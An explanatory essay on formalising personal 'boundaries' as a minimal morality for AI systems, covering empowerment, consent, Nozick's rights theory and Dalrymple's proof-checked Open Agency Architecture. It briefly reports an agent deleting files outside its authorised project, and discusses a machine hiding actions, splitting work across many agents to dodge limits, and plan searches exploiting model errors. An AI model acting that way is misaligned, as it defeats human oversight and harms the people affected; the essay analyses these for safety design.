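*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes a similar proposal he made in August 2022. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of something that works.) He imagined a "night watchman", a single AI system that would guarantee everyone's basic security and do nothing else. It would give each citizen a score of zero or below, based on how badly others had violated the citizen's boundary and how far the citizen's access to natural resources fell below a baseline. The system's score for the whole world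 would be the lowest of these scores.

Under this rule, destroying Ann's food counts against the machine, because her lack of food lowers the score directly. Using the minimum also prevents the system from offsetting Ann's hunger by giving more to people who have plenty.

But the minimum depends only on the worst-off person's score. Suppose a flood has cut Ben off, and nothing the system does can raise his score above −5 this week. If everyone else falls from 0 to −4.9, the minimum is still −5. The usual remedy is to compare outcomes by the worst-off person's score first, then by the next worst-off person's if those scores tie, and so on. The system would then have a reason to help Ann even when it couldn't help Ben.

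The baseline is harder to settle. Access to a river is enough for someone who can walk to it and carry water home, but not for someone who can't. A person with diabetes needs insulin, which is not a natural resource. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* also quotes an explanation that, under Dalrymple's later plan, protecting boundaries would help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. If the guaranteed goods included medical care, the system could offer treatment without forcing it on anyone.

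Any such list will leave things out. Commenters under Lakin's post mention isolating someone as an easy way to cause harm without crossing their boundary. A machine could give Ann air, water, food and insulin for the rest of her life and make sure that she never met another human being. Designers could add company to the list, but Cederborg distrusts this kind of patching. Still, even a short, incomplete list would be worth having because it would prevent mass starvation.

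### An environment hospitable enough to live in

Critch's own mathematics in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes a condition that could make the list unnecessary, namely that an organism's surroundings stay "sufficiently hospitable". As a requirement on an AI system, this would forbid changing Ann's surroundings in ways that left her unable to keep making decisions. It would cover starvation and bad air without naming either, as well as hazards nobody has listed, such as a new chemical that kills crops.

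The definition doesn't cover a comfortable prison. If a machine keeps Ann in a cell with good food, a warm bed and a doctor, she will still decide what to think about and when to sleep. Her decision rule may go on describing her for another fifty years, so the cell can count as hospitable.

Another problem is that Critch's condition describes what organisms need but not who must provide it. A drought makes the surroundings inhospitable even if nobody caused it, and a system that had to prevent this everywhere would have to manage the weather. If the system only had to avoid making things worse, the choice of baseline would matter again, and withdrawing support from people who depended on it might count as doing nothing.

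A person's surroundings also include other people. One commenter on Critch's post describes two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't keep any personal space however considerate they are. The obvious solution is to open the door. A rule that only covers how they treat each other would miss the main problem, which is that they are locked in.

### Extending the boundary to home and property

Lakin suggests in his post that people might formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property as well as those of persons. A participant in the thread says that if boundaries extend as far as property rights, they could cover the destruction of food. Whether such boundaries would also rule out enclosing the house in concrete would depend on how much of the law they include.

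The commenter who had asked about the food replied that his food sources belong to a farmer. A machine that burned the farmer's crops would violate the farmer's boundary, so the extended rule would still protect the commenter indirectly. But the machine could buy the crops at a good price and let them rot. The farmer would be content and nobody would have damaged anyone's property, but the people who depended on the farm would have nothing to eat.

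A boundary drawn around a person's property has a similar loophole. If a machine buys all the land around Ann's house, it can wall her in without touching anything she owns. Many legal systems give the owner of surrounded land a right of way across a neighbour's land, because ownership alone doesn't protect people from this. But a right of way depends on what people need to do, which can't be determined by measuring the house and the wall.

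Philosophers disagree about whether the mathematics could justify a wider boundary. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Markov blankets to argue that the boundary of a mind sometimes extends beyond the individual to include things in the environment. On this view, Ann's notebook might be part of her mind if she relies on it as she relies on her memory, and a machine that altered it would be interfering with her directly. Facchin replies in *Extended predictive minds* that Markov blankets don't help settle whether minds extend in this way. This fits the earlier difficulty that a blanket can be drawn around almost anything. A better argument for protecting the notebook would probably be based on what losing it would do to Ann.

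Once boundaries include shared things, they overlap. Suppose four people share a home that counts as inside each person's boundary, and each makes ten changes a day that the others can't predict, such as moving a chair or finishing the milk. Each change crosses the other three people's boundaries, which makes 120 crossings a day in a household where nobody has a serious complaint.

Groups make the overlap worse. One participant in Lakin's thread argues that friendships, families and companies have boundaries of their own, and compares losing an internet connection to cutting a membrane that had stretched between people. This participant would combine all possible boundaries into a weighted total, with most of the weight on individual humans. That might work as a summary of what to protect, but the outcome of nearly every conflict between Ann and her family would depend on the weights, which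 information theory doesn't provide.

### Too narrow or too wide

The commenter who predicted that every definition would be too narrow or too wide had these problems in mind. A rule with a wide boundary would have to rely on implied consent to tell acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones, "at which point the 'membrane' isn't doing any work". The commenter concludes that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety.

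Another participant offers a conjecture that would make this more exact. If we picked a required property of a boundary at random, without referring to what is inside, it would usually be either too weak to keep an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that it frustrates the preferences of whoever is there. This is a counting argument, and the participant admits that such arguments have been criticized. Even if it's correct, we can't infer much from it about properties that people choose carefully. Programmers write working programs even though most random strings of characters aren't working programs.

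The examples so far suggest that a single boundary with a single rule is either too narrow or too wide. Critch's boundary allows starvation, while a boundary around the shared home would make finishing the milk an offence. Several layers with different rules would be more workable. A strict rule could cover the body, a weaker one the home, and a very weak one the street, where overlap is normal. The law already does something like this by treating assault, burglary and obstruction of a road as separate offences. But someone would have to write a rule for each layer and decide which takes priority when they conflict, so the definition would no longer be short or free of disputed judgements.

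### What a person's actions can still achieve

Instead of extending the boundary outward, one can measure how much the person inside is still able to do. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives:

$$\mathrm{Emp} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1};\, P_{t+n}).$$

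The formula measures how much information Ann could put into her future perceptions by choosing her next $n$ actions. Because it takes a maximum, the result depends on what she could do, regardless of what she actually does.

Suppose Ann can reach any of eight rooms and can tell which one she is in. By choosing a room she can produce any of eight outcomes, so her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a machine locks six of the rooms, she has two left, and her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If it locks her in one room, her empowerment is 0. Infiltration is 0 in all three cases, because the locks act on the doors, and Ann learns about the locks by seeing and pushing the doors.

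Unreliable control also lowers empowerment. If Ann can choose between two rooms but ends up in the wrong room 10% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

Channel capacity was used earlier to measure how strongly a machine could act on Ann, and its drawback was that it counted attacks nobody was making. Counting unused possibilities is an advantage when measuring how strongly Ann could act on her surroundings, because a room she never enters still matters to her freedom if she could enter it.

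Empowerment also helps with the prisoner. Adding more concrete doesn't change her empowerment, which is already 0 for leaving the house. But a rule could set a minimum level for everyone, and she would be below it. Nobody would first have to decide which of the two walls had trapped her. The rule would still need to give someone a duty to act when a person is below the minimum.

The measure counts options regardless of whether they are worth having. If the machine locks Ann in one room with a television that has 1,024 distinct channels, her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 10. Eight identical cells count as much as a kitchen, a garden, a workshop and five other rooms. Designers could count only outcomes that differ in ways people care about, but they would then need to know what people care about, which the work on boundaries was meant to make unnecessary.

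An AI system that tried to maximise Ann's empowerment might also hurt other people. Suppose it gives her a switch that locks or unlocks the four rooms Ben uses, and lets her see whether they are locked. She can now produce sixteen outcomes instead of eight, so her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4. Whenever she locks Ben into one of the rooms, his empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports a similar effect in simulations with several people. Assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence over the surroundings. Training them to increase everyone's empowerment together reduced the problem, but the person they were assisting did less well.

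Maximising a person's options is probably the wrong goal even when only one person is involved, since people give up options on purpose when they marry, have children or make appointments. Requiring a minimum is safer, because people can still give up options until they reach it. A minimum also doesn't reward the system for giving Ann power over Ben, and it prohibits locking him in.

### Power that nobody has used

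Suppose all eight of Ann's rooms are open, and the machine could lock six of them at any time but never has. Infiltration is 0, and her empowerment is 3 bits, the same as if the doors had no locks.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say she is still less free. He defends a republican idea of freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power one doesn't control. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but the slave can act only because the master allows it, and has good reason to keep the master in a good mood.

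A variant of empowerment can represent the difference. Ann's guaranteed empowerment is the lowest empowerment that the machine could leave her with by using the powers it has.

| Ann's situation | Infiltration | Empowerment | Guaranteed empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open rooms, which the machine can't lock | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight open rooms, of which the machine could lock six | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
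| The machine has locked six rooms and can't lock the other two | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The machine has locked her in one room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One locked room with a television that the machine can't switch off | 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Guaranteed empowerment would give decades of warning before dependence on the system that runs the economy led to starvation. While people still know how to farm, they could feed themselves if the system stopped. As the last farmers retire, people's empowerment may rise because they can get more from the system, but what they could do without it falls towards nothing. However, as the television example shows, this variant still doesn't distinguish valuable options from trivial ones.

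Pettit doesn't object to power as such. A police force can have the power to lock people up without dominating them, if they can challenge its decisions in court and vote out the politicians who direct it. Cederborg's condition is similar in that it requires influence over what a powerful system will want to do to the people in its power.

Non-domination is a difficult standard for Dalrymple's night watchman to meet. The system would protect people from one another, which it could do only if it were stronger than all of them. Dalrymple accepts that the result would be disastrous if its robustness ever failed. Someone who worries only about interference can be satisfied with very strong evidence that the system will behave well. For Pettit, that evidence would show only that the system is a kindly master, and people would also need a way to overrule it or switch it off.

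Taken strictly, the standard might forbid building any mind far more capable than people, since its abilities alone could give it power over people that they don't control. A weaker version could still rule out some kinds of dependence. For example, before a system took over the world's farms, it might have to leave enough land, seed and trained farmers outside its control for people to feed themselves if it stopped. Food would cost more because people would have to pay to maintain this reserve, much as hospitals pay for backup generators.

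## Consent, surgery and small unavoidable crossings

People often want someone to cross their boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who consents to a surgeon cutting into her body to remove a tumour. If the rule banned all crossings, she could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the operation.

Counting bits can't distinguish the surgeon from an attacker. Suppose the surgeon may cut Ann in any of eight equally likely places, and nothing in her present state or perceptions shows which. Infiltration is then 3 bits, the same as if a mugger with a knife chose among those eight places. Ann agreed to the operation, but the formula doesn't account for consent.

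### The two paramecia

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled pond creatures named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

A decision rule can permit a crossing without being able to predict what will enter. Suppose Alex carries one of two gene variants with equal probability, and Bailey can't detect which. Bailey's rule can predict that Bailey will open, but not which variant will enter. Infiltration is 1 bit, the same as if Alex had forced its way in, so the permission must come from what Bailey did beforehand.

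The mathematics can represent this, though Critch doesn't write it out. Infiltration at a tick is an average over the creature's possible present states, so it splits into two parts. If $O$ is the set of states in which the creature has opened its boundary, and $x = (v, a, p)$ is its present state, then

$$\mathrm{Infil}_t = \underbrace{\sum_{x \in O} P(x)\, I(X'; E_t \mid x)}_{\text{permitted}} + \underbrace{\sum_{x \notin O} P(x)\, I(X'; E_t \mid x)}_{\text{violation}},$$

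where $X'$ is the next inside state and action. If Bailey opens at one tick in ten and a variant enters each time, the permitted part is 0.1 bit and the violation is 0.

One commenter on Critch's post objected to treating such openings as unusual, as something living things only "sometimes" do. The commenter compared boundaries to cars, which are so useful that people might forget to get out of them, and thought overusing boundaries leads to loneliness. If that's right, the rules for opening a boundary matter as much as the rules for protecting it.

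### What a boundary protocol would have to say

Under the set $O$, a boundary is either open or closed, and anyone may bring in anything while it's open. Ann wants to let one surgeon remove one tumour, but she doesn't want a stranger to take a kidney while she is unconscious.

A boundary protocol would have to specify who may cross, what they may change and when the permission ends. It would also need a way to withdraw permission, which is difficult during surgery because Ann can't speak and the surgeon can't safely stop halfway. The protocol would need a record of her consent as well. Ann's signature is on a form in the environment, where someone could forge it, but her memory of signing isn't much safer, since she might lose it.

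Dalrymple would prefer working protocols to his own version. He hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from other researchers, could indicate how to fill in the missing mathematics.

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place on 10–12 February 2024, four days after the dialogue appeared. Lakin lists Critch, Dalrymple, Garrabrant and Demski among the attendees. A Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in April to develop the mathematics of boundaries for eventual real-world use. Many of its participants specialized in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine.

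A participant writes in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) that the group was still negotiating the meaning of "system" and "dynamics" when it should have been discussing "boundary" and "boundary violation". The participant proposes exact definitions of a system, its interface and an interaction between systems, but leaves time and the parts of a system for later. The phrase "boundary protocol" comes up only in an aside about throwing a party. Neither workshop seems to have produced a formal definition of one.

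The closest recent work, Kadaboina's *Anumati* (2026), concerns permission between programs. It addresses the problem that an AI agent can accept another agent's terms of service but can't prove that it understood or kept them. Existing security protocols establish who may use a service, but not under what conditions. *Anumati* adds records of the terms, the consent and whether the agent followed the terms. Programs can add entries to the history but can't rewrite it, and a formal specification describes how consent begins, changes and ends.

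Such records would help with forged signatures and outdated permissions. But in the model, written terms already establish what the parties agreed to, while a surgeon's permission to "do what is necessary" needs interpretation.

Consent is hard to withdraw even when it is given to software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails, but the restaurant still has the address. Other agents may keep acting on permission that the user has withdrawn. Changes to a person's body or mind can be just as hard to reverse, so a protocol can't rely on her being able to withdraw consent later.

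### The electrician

Critch illustrates limited permission with an electrician who repairs something in your home. By default, you are the boundary between the electrician and your home, so the electrician may affect your home only through your decisions. Once you let the electrician in, the repair becomes a second boundary, and the electrician may affect the rest of your life only through the electrical work you agreed to.

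The electrician's permission doesn't cover an action just because it would have a good result or involves electrical work. The electrician may not sneak in to unplug your living-room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. Critch imagines an electrician who hacks your broken thermostat to send messages to your mother from your email account. Even a message that only asked her to bring wire cutters for the job would violate other boundaries, because you never let the electrician use your account.

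Critch doesn't want anyone to enforce these boundaries strictly. If the electrician overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and jokes about it, nobody should complain to the company. Critch even finds some comfort in small crossings that turn out to be harmless.

The second boundary suggests a measure similar to infiltration: how much we can learn about the rest of your life from the electrician's behaviour once we know the full state of the repair. If the electrician reads your diary and tells your neighbours what is in it, the measure detects a leak. But if "the repair" includes everything the thermostat does, the email passes through the permitted channel and scores 0. To exclude it, someone has to say that the purpose of the repair was heating. Critch's example depends on that purpose, which we can't work out by counting bits.

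*Options, Not Clicks* shows that software can enforce limits of this kind when someone has defined them well. Its program, ConLeash, checks whether each step an AI agent takes goes beyond what the user has authorised. In 50 recorded sessions, the researchers labelled 291 steps as crossings, and ConLeash detected 278 of them, or 95.5% (*Options, Not Clicks* (2026)). In one case, a user had authorised work on one project and the agent deleted something in another. A competing method that checks whether an operation is inherently risky missed many crossings because it treats most work on local files as safe.

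The comparison supports Critch's emphasis on scope, since the same deletion can be fine in one folder and a serious violation in another. But files belong to named projects, and a program can detect which project an agent is changing. It's much less clear where a treatment for depression ends and a change to someone's personality begins.

### Permission that should not count

If Ann counts as permitting whatever her decision rule leads her to accept, permission obtained by manipulation is as valid as any other. The machine that showed her only the encouraging fact about her operation would have valid consent, because it reached her through her senses and her own rule led her to accept.

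Judging permission by the rule Ann had before anyone interfered with her would partly fix this. If a machine first alters her brain without permission and she then agrees to everything, the later agreements wouldn't count. This works against implants and drugs but not against persuasion, because words that enter through the senses involve no earlier crossing.

Philosophers usually add conditions to consent. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, says consent can permit what would otherwise be a violation if it is "clearheaded and informed". He grants that the idea needs elaboration, that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether someone has given such consent, and that people can debate whether anyone can consent to torture or slavery. Critch's formula includes neither condition. Both concern the quality of Ann's thinking, which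 is harder to measure than whether she said yes.

Threats are a separate problem because a threatened person can be clearheaded and well informed. Suppose a robber with a gun tells Ann to swallow a pill. She correctly concludes that swallowing it is safer than refusing, and she does. Her decision rule has opened her boundary, just as Bailey's did.

Robert Nozick draws a distinction about payments that might help here. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a line around each person in "moral space" and asks when others may cross it. In the fourth chapter, *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, he says that someone who pays a protection racket gains nothing that she wouldn't have had if the racketeers had left her alone. We can test permissions in the same way by asking whether Ann would be at least as well off if the other party had nothing to do with her. She would be in the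 robber's case, but not in the surgeon's, because she would still have the tumour.

The test also catches a machine that gives Ann an illness and then asks for access to her body to cure it. The result is less clear for a machine that already runs the farms and offers to keep feeding her if she accepts a brain implant. If the machine stopped dealing with her today, she would starve, but if it had never existed, other people would be growing food. "Well off" also brings Ann's preferences back into a definition that was supposed to do without them.

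### Breath, alcohol and other small crossings

For many crossings, nobody can ask everyone affected. A factory's smoke reaches people who have never heard of the factory, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises a similar question about bystanders who never dealt with an AI agent. Even if each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to the smoke, all of them would agree in only about one in 22,000 cases.

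Breathing out sends carbon dioxide into other people's lungs. Noise shakes their bodies as well as their eardrums, and radio waves warm them very slightly. If the limit on infiltration were zero, people could hardly live near one another, so there has to be a higher threshold and some basis for setting it.

Evan Miyazono, who took part in the first workshop, asked in a comment under Dalrymple's dialogue with Lakin what toxins he could feed someone, and how much, before it became a violation. His examples were the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. He found it hard to think of one rule that would convince everybody, though he said this might reflect his own limits.

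The formula doesn't supply a threshold, so whoever chooses the model's level of detail in effect sets the threshold. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone adds ethanol to Ben's juice, and he can't taste it. Critch defines the inside state as a complete physical description, so if it includes the contents of Ben's stomach, one drop changes it as surely as a lethal dose does, and each scores 1 bit. If the model records only whether Ben is conscious, the drop scores 0, but so does a dose that makes him drunk and leaves him conscious.

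Miyazono also asks whether euthanasia is always a violation if a bodily boundary is based on the continuation of life. A patient who asks for euthanasia has opened her boundary, as Bailey did in Critch's example, but Bailey's decision rule continued to operate and hers will not. Nozick would say that she may permit it, because he thinks people may permit anything that doesn't break an obligation to a third party. He notes that John Locke would disagree, since Locke held that people have no right to kill themselves and so can't pass that right to anyone else. Counting the bits that cross the boundary can't settle this disagreement.

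His question of when a baby gets its own boundary raises the problem of who may give permission for the baby. A newborn's own decision rule doesn't allow a vaccination, and her crying suggests she would refuse it. Her parents decide for her, but at some age they should no longer be able to. Countries set that age at a particular birthday because they need a definite rule, but nothing measurable about information flow changes on that day.

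Miyazono suggests accepting that people must choose some boundaries by preference, as they do with property and the powers of a town. AI systems could then follow the boundaries that the law already protects, which would make the systems easier to deploy. This would at least provide numerical limits where the law has them, such as for noise or chemicals in water. But the systems would also inherit any flaws in those laws, and lawmakers set most of the limits with human polluters in mind.

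A limit for each source doesn't limit the total. Suppose no source may cause more than a millionth of a bit of infiltration per tick, and a billion independent sources each cause half of that. Each is comfortably within the limit, but together they cause at least

$$10^9 \times 0.5 \times 10^{-6} = 500 \text{ bits per tick}.$$

The total can be larger than the sum because sources may combine. Suppose one factory releases an acid and another an alkali, each on the toss of a fair coin. Ann is fine if both or neither release anything, but either chemical alone makes her ill. An observer who knows what only one factory did learns nothing about her health, so each factory scores 0 bits by itself, but one who knows what both did can tell whether she is ill, which is 1 bit.

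A capable machine could get around a per-source limit by dividing its work among a billion small agents. Designers could count everything under one controller as a single source, but they would then have to find out who controls what. If they limited the total across all sources instead, a person could exceed the limit just by breathing out when others had nearly used it up.

Nozick saw this problem in pollution. If a polluter costs each of 200 million people in the United States 20 cents, nobody will bother to sue, though the total is $40 million. If a thousand polluters do the same, each person loses $200 and still has no single polluter worth suing. Nozick suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public, but only to show that some arrangement might work. Deciding which small acts to allow requires an authority that can compare their value, and he couldn't see what would entitle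 anyone to make that choice where there is no government.

### Whether compensation is enough

Nozick considers at length whether a protector could allow every crossing as long as the person who caused it paid for the harm, and he gives several reasons against this.

One is that people who expect to escape will not be deterred. Let $p$ be the chance of being caught, $G$ the gain from crossing, and $C$, $D$ and $E$ the costs of compensation, of the ordeal of a trial, and of the investigation. Deterrence looks unlikely if

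$$p\,(C + D + E) < (1 - p)\,G.$$

If the gain is $1,000 and the costs add up to $3,000, crossing is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A machine that hides its actions well could keep its chance of being caught far below that.

Compensation also divides the benefits unfairly. Suppose Ann would let a company test a device on her for as little as $100, and the company would pay up to $500. If they negotiated, the price would fall between those amounts. If the company may test the device without asking and then compensate her for her loss, she gets $100 and the company keeps the entire $400 difference.

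Nozick argues that we have to consider the effects of permitting an act as well as the effects of the act itself, because permission can cause fear. If someone told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you in full if he did, you would spend the month afraid. He could compensate you for your fear as well, but other people would also be afraid, and most of them would never become victims or receive anything. Their fear scores 0 on infiltration because people learn through their senses what others may do to them.

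These arguments are stronger against a rich and capable AI system than against a human neighbour. If the system could afford to compensate everybody, a rule that required only compensation would let it do anything to anyone, except cause harms that no payment can make up for, such as death.

But Nozick doesn't want to prohibit every crossing without prior consent either. Sometimes nobody can ask the person, or asking would be more trouble than the act is worth. He gives the example of someone who can communicate only after a brain operation, so asking for permission would itself require a crossing. An unconscious accident victim is a more familiar case. Few people would fear a rule that let doctors save them, so his argument from fear doesn't apply here. A boundary protocol would need a similar exception.

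Full compensation means leaving the victim no worse off than if the crossing hadn't happened. Nozick admits that he "shamelessly" ignores the general difficulties with that comparison, such as what baseline to use if the victim's situation was already getting worse. Dalrymple can't ignore those difficulties, because his definition depends on the same kind of comparison. His test also uses what is typical for humans, which resembles Nozick's attempt to decide which risky activities are normal. Nozick found that almost any two acts count as the same or different depending on how one describes them. For example, playing Russian roulette on someone can also be described as having fun.

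### Acts that only risk a crossing

Most dangerous acts harm nobody. For example, a driver may pass thousands of pedestrians without hitting one. Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation.

Nozick considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding an act if the result is too large. But in the tradition he defends, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. If we value a death at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is also worth a penny, so exposing a person to that risk would violate their rights. He can't see a principled way to draw the line anywhere else.

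This difficulty is worse for the formal definitions. A one-in-a-billion attack causes about 0.00000003 bits of infiltration, and somebody still has to decide whether that is too much. Nozick's product at least distinguishes a risk of death from a risk of losing a penny, whereas infiltration is the same for both.

Even a good measure of risk wouldn't be enough to decide which acts to allow. Nozick points out that running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette using a gun with enough chambers. Society allows the trains because they are useful. A single risk limit for all acts would have to permit both or forbid both.

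Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Each person accepts some danger from other people's driving in return for being able to drive. Nozick thinks this would cause constant minor unfairness and some major unfairness. A child who dies in an accident, for example, never gets a comparable benefit. The exchange would be much more one-sided with an AI system that keeps copies of itself in several places. A road accident can't kill such a system, so it would impose a risk of death on people without accepting a comparable risk from them.

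## Turning the definition into a rule an AI follows

Even if people agreed on what counts as a violation, they could give an AI system either of two rules: never violate anyone's boundary, or minimize violations, whoever commits them. The rules conflict when the system can prevent violations only by committing one.

### Committing violations and preventing them

Suppose a man is about to poison five people. A machine could stop him by locking the cabinet where he keeps the poison, but it needs a code that only Ann knows, and she refuses to reveal it. The machine could read the code from her brain. Let $a$ be the number of boundary violations the machine commits and $b$ the number that other people commit. Reading Ann's mind gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, while leaving her alone gives $a = 0$ and $b = 5$. A rule that requires $a = 0$ therefore forbids the machine from reading her mind, but a rule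 that minimises $a + b$ requires it to, because the total is 1 instead of 5.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls the first kind of rule a *side constraint*, because it limits how someone may pursue a goal and is not itself a goal. He calls the second a "utilitarianism of rights". In his example, a mob will kill people and burn buildings in part of a town unless someone punishes a person known to be innocent. Minimising violations could require the punishment, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick favours side constraints because people lead separate lives. Someone sacrificed for others gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being whose overall good makes up for her loss. He leaves open whether a side constraint may give way to prevent a catastrophe.

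A rule to minimise boundary violations can go badly wrong. Suppose everyone suffers one minor violation a year. Killing someone with 40 years left to live is one violation and prevents 40, so a system that only counted violations would kill her. Designers could make a death count as much as 1,000 minor violations, but the system would then kill one person to prevent 1,001 minor violations.

Dalrymple's night watchman avoids such sums because its score for the world is the score of the worst-off citizen. But if having one's mind read is as bad as being poisoned, the worst-off citizen has the same score whether the machine reads Ann's mind or lets five people be poisoned, so the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer either. If being poisoned is worse, the machine reads Ann's mind to prevent the poisonings.

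A strict side constraint has the opposite problem. The poisoner has a boundary too, so the machine couldn't even grab his arm. A commenter under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which most people and countries would have considered ethical. Someone replying wondered whether the theory needs a rule like "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this comes to utilitarianism. An exception for defending people against an attacker seems better. It would let the machine restrain the poisoner and still forbid it to read Ann's mind. Dalrymple similarly wrote in February 2023 that a night watchman should be able to threaten force, but perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Someone would still have to determine who the aggressor is, and in many real conflicts each side blames the other.

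Lakin disagrees with making an AI system minimise violations and would rather help people strengthen their own boundaries. His compilation includes a model for this from computer security. Mark Miller has worked on systems in which a program can use a resource only if it holds permission, a limit that cryptography can enforce. As Lakin understands him, Miller thinks that the danger from AI comes mainly from gross imbalances of power, and that safety comes from good security rather than an absence of threats.

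This approach needs no protector strong enough to violate everyone's boundary, which is a major advantage. It also lets Ann decide what to let through her boundary. But it works only as long as defences keep up with attacks. People can encrypt their messages, but nobody knows how to make a mind secure against a superhuman persuader, and a newborn or an unconscious patient can't strengthen her own boundary.

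### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple aims for less than a complete ethics for machines. In December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). It says that people can find a set of features of possible histories of the world, each scored at zero or below, such that humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe if all the scores stay near zero. People must be able to understand the features, and keeping the scores near zero must be feasible with available science.

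He was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. *Safety First* quotes the relation he hopes for, which in slightly simpler words is

$$\text{all the principles humanity would ideally endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}.$$

$Q$ is the property the machine must preserve. It has to be strong enough to rule out extinction, and weak enough that any set of principles people would accept on full reflection already includes it. A wide range of properties meets both conditions, so $Q$ doesn't have to be exactly right.

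A strict ban on crossings, though, neither follows from people's ideal principles nor implies survival. Those principles would surely permit surgery on an unconscious accident victim, which the ban would forbid. And an AI system that took over the economy and then stopped supplying food could obey the ban while everyone starved. To serve as $Q$, a boundary rule needs exceptions as well as additions. Dalrymple accepts that it needs additions, such as a guarantee that everyone has enough resources for at least their previous standard of living.

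*Safety First* also quotes his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. This illustrates well how a crude limit can protect something complicated. But a decibel limit works because people have sound meters and understand how loud noise damages ears, and nobody has a comparable instrument for boundaries.

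The rule would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which grows inside the boundary, so a machine that removed a tumour uninvited would be crossing the boundary. Leaving out cancer is tolerable in a rule for human survival, since cancer won't kill everyone at once, whereas a pandemic might. But the rule must be about crossings in general to require the machine to stop a natural virus, because a side constraint on the machine's own actions would only forbid it to release one.

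The commenter who described the AI-run economy thinks no finite list of prohibitions could ensure humanity's survival, partly because boundaries exist at many levels, such as animals, organisations and countries, and people can describe each level with many theories. The commenter doubts that a single rule could resolve all the conflicts among them, and would treat rules as one tool among several for working out what is ethical.

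That objection is convincing against a finite list as a complete ethics, but Dalrymple claims only that a list could make survival very likely for a limited time. Most conflicts between a family's boundary and a person's wouldn't end in extinction. A plan that satisfies every item on the list but still kills everyone is a greater threat to his hypothesis. The time limit matters too. *Safety First* quotes him as optimistic about finding requirements that ensure safety for a few weeks, and warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet in the Open Agency Architecture he suggests that the main policy might run for "some number of decades".

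### Checking plans in a model of the world

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture separates understanding the world from planning and acting. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler similarly recommends combining human guidance with delegated AI work rather than using a single opaque agent. In Dalrymple's version, people and AI tools first build a scientific model of the world that people can understand. They write their requirements in the model's language, and another AI system searches for a plan. Before anyone carries out the plan, a checking program has to prove that it meets the requirements.

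The model consists of a range of probability distributions, because nobody knows exactly how the world works. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be that range, and let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable probability of failure. One way to write the requirement is

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{some feature falls too far below } 0 \mid \text{plan}) \le \delta.$$

Suppose $\delta$, the highest failure probability allowed, is 1%, and a plan's failure probability is 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% under three different models. The average is 0.8%, but the plan fails the check because the probability under one model exceeds 1%. AI systems may help find proofs faster, but the checker verifies every proof regardless of its source, so a false proof from an AI can't be accepted.

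The choice of feature still matters. If the feature were Critch's infiltration, calculated after fixing the plan, a plan certain to attack Ann would score 0 and pass. The feature needs either a comparison with what would happen if the machine did nothing or a fixed model of how Ann normally behaves.

Dalrymple also wants AI tools that look for loopholes by generating histories that satisfy the current requirements but people would strongly reject. Such a tool might show people the case in which everyone starves, and they could then add food to the list. It wouldn't help with harms that people fail to recognise when they see them.

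A proof also covers only the model. Dalrymple once made this criticism of the AI researcher Stuart Russell's hope of building provably beneficial AI, but later came to think that good enough models are possible if they represent uncertainty as a range. One commenter on the architecture pointed out that any system able to find a plan with such a proof puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find one that passes because of an error in the model. An accurate model is harder to build for boundaries than for most engineering problems, because it has to include people and represent which processes are inside them.

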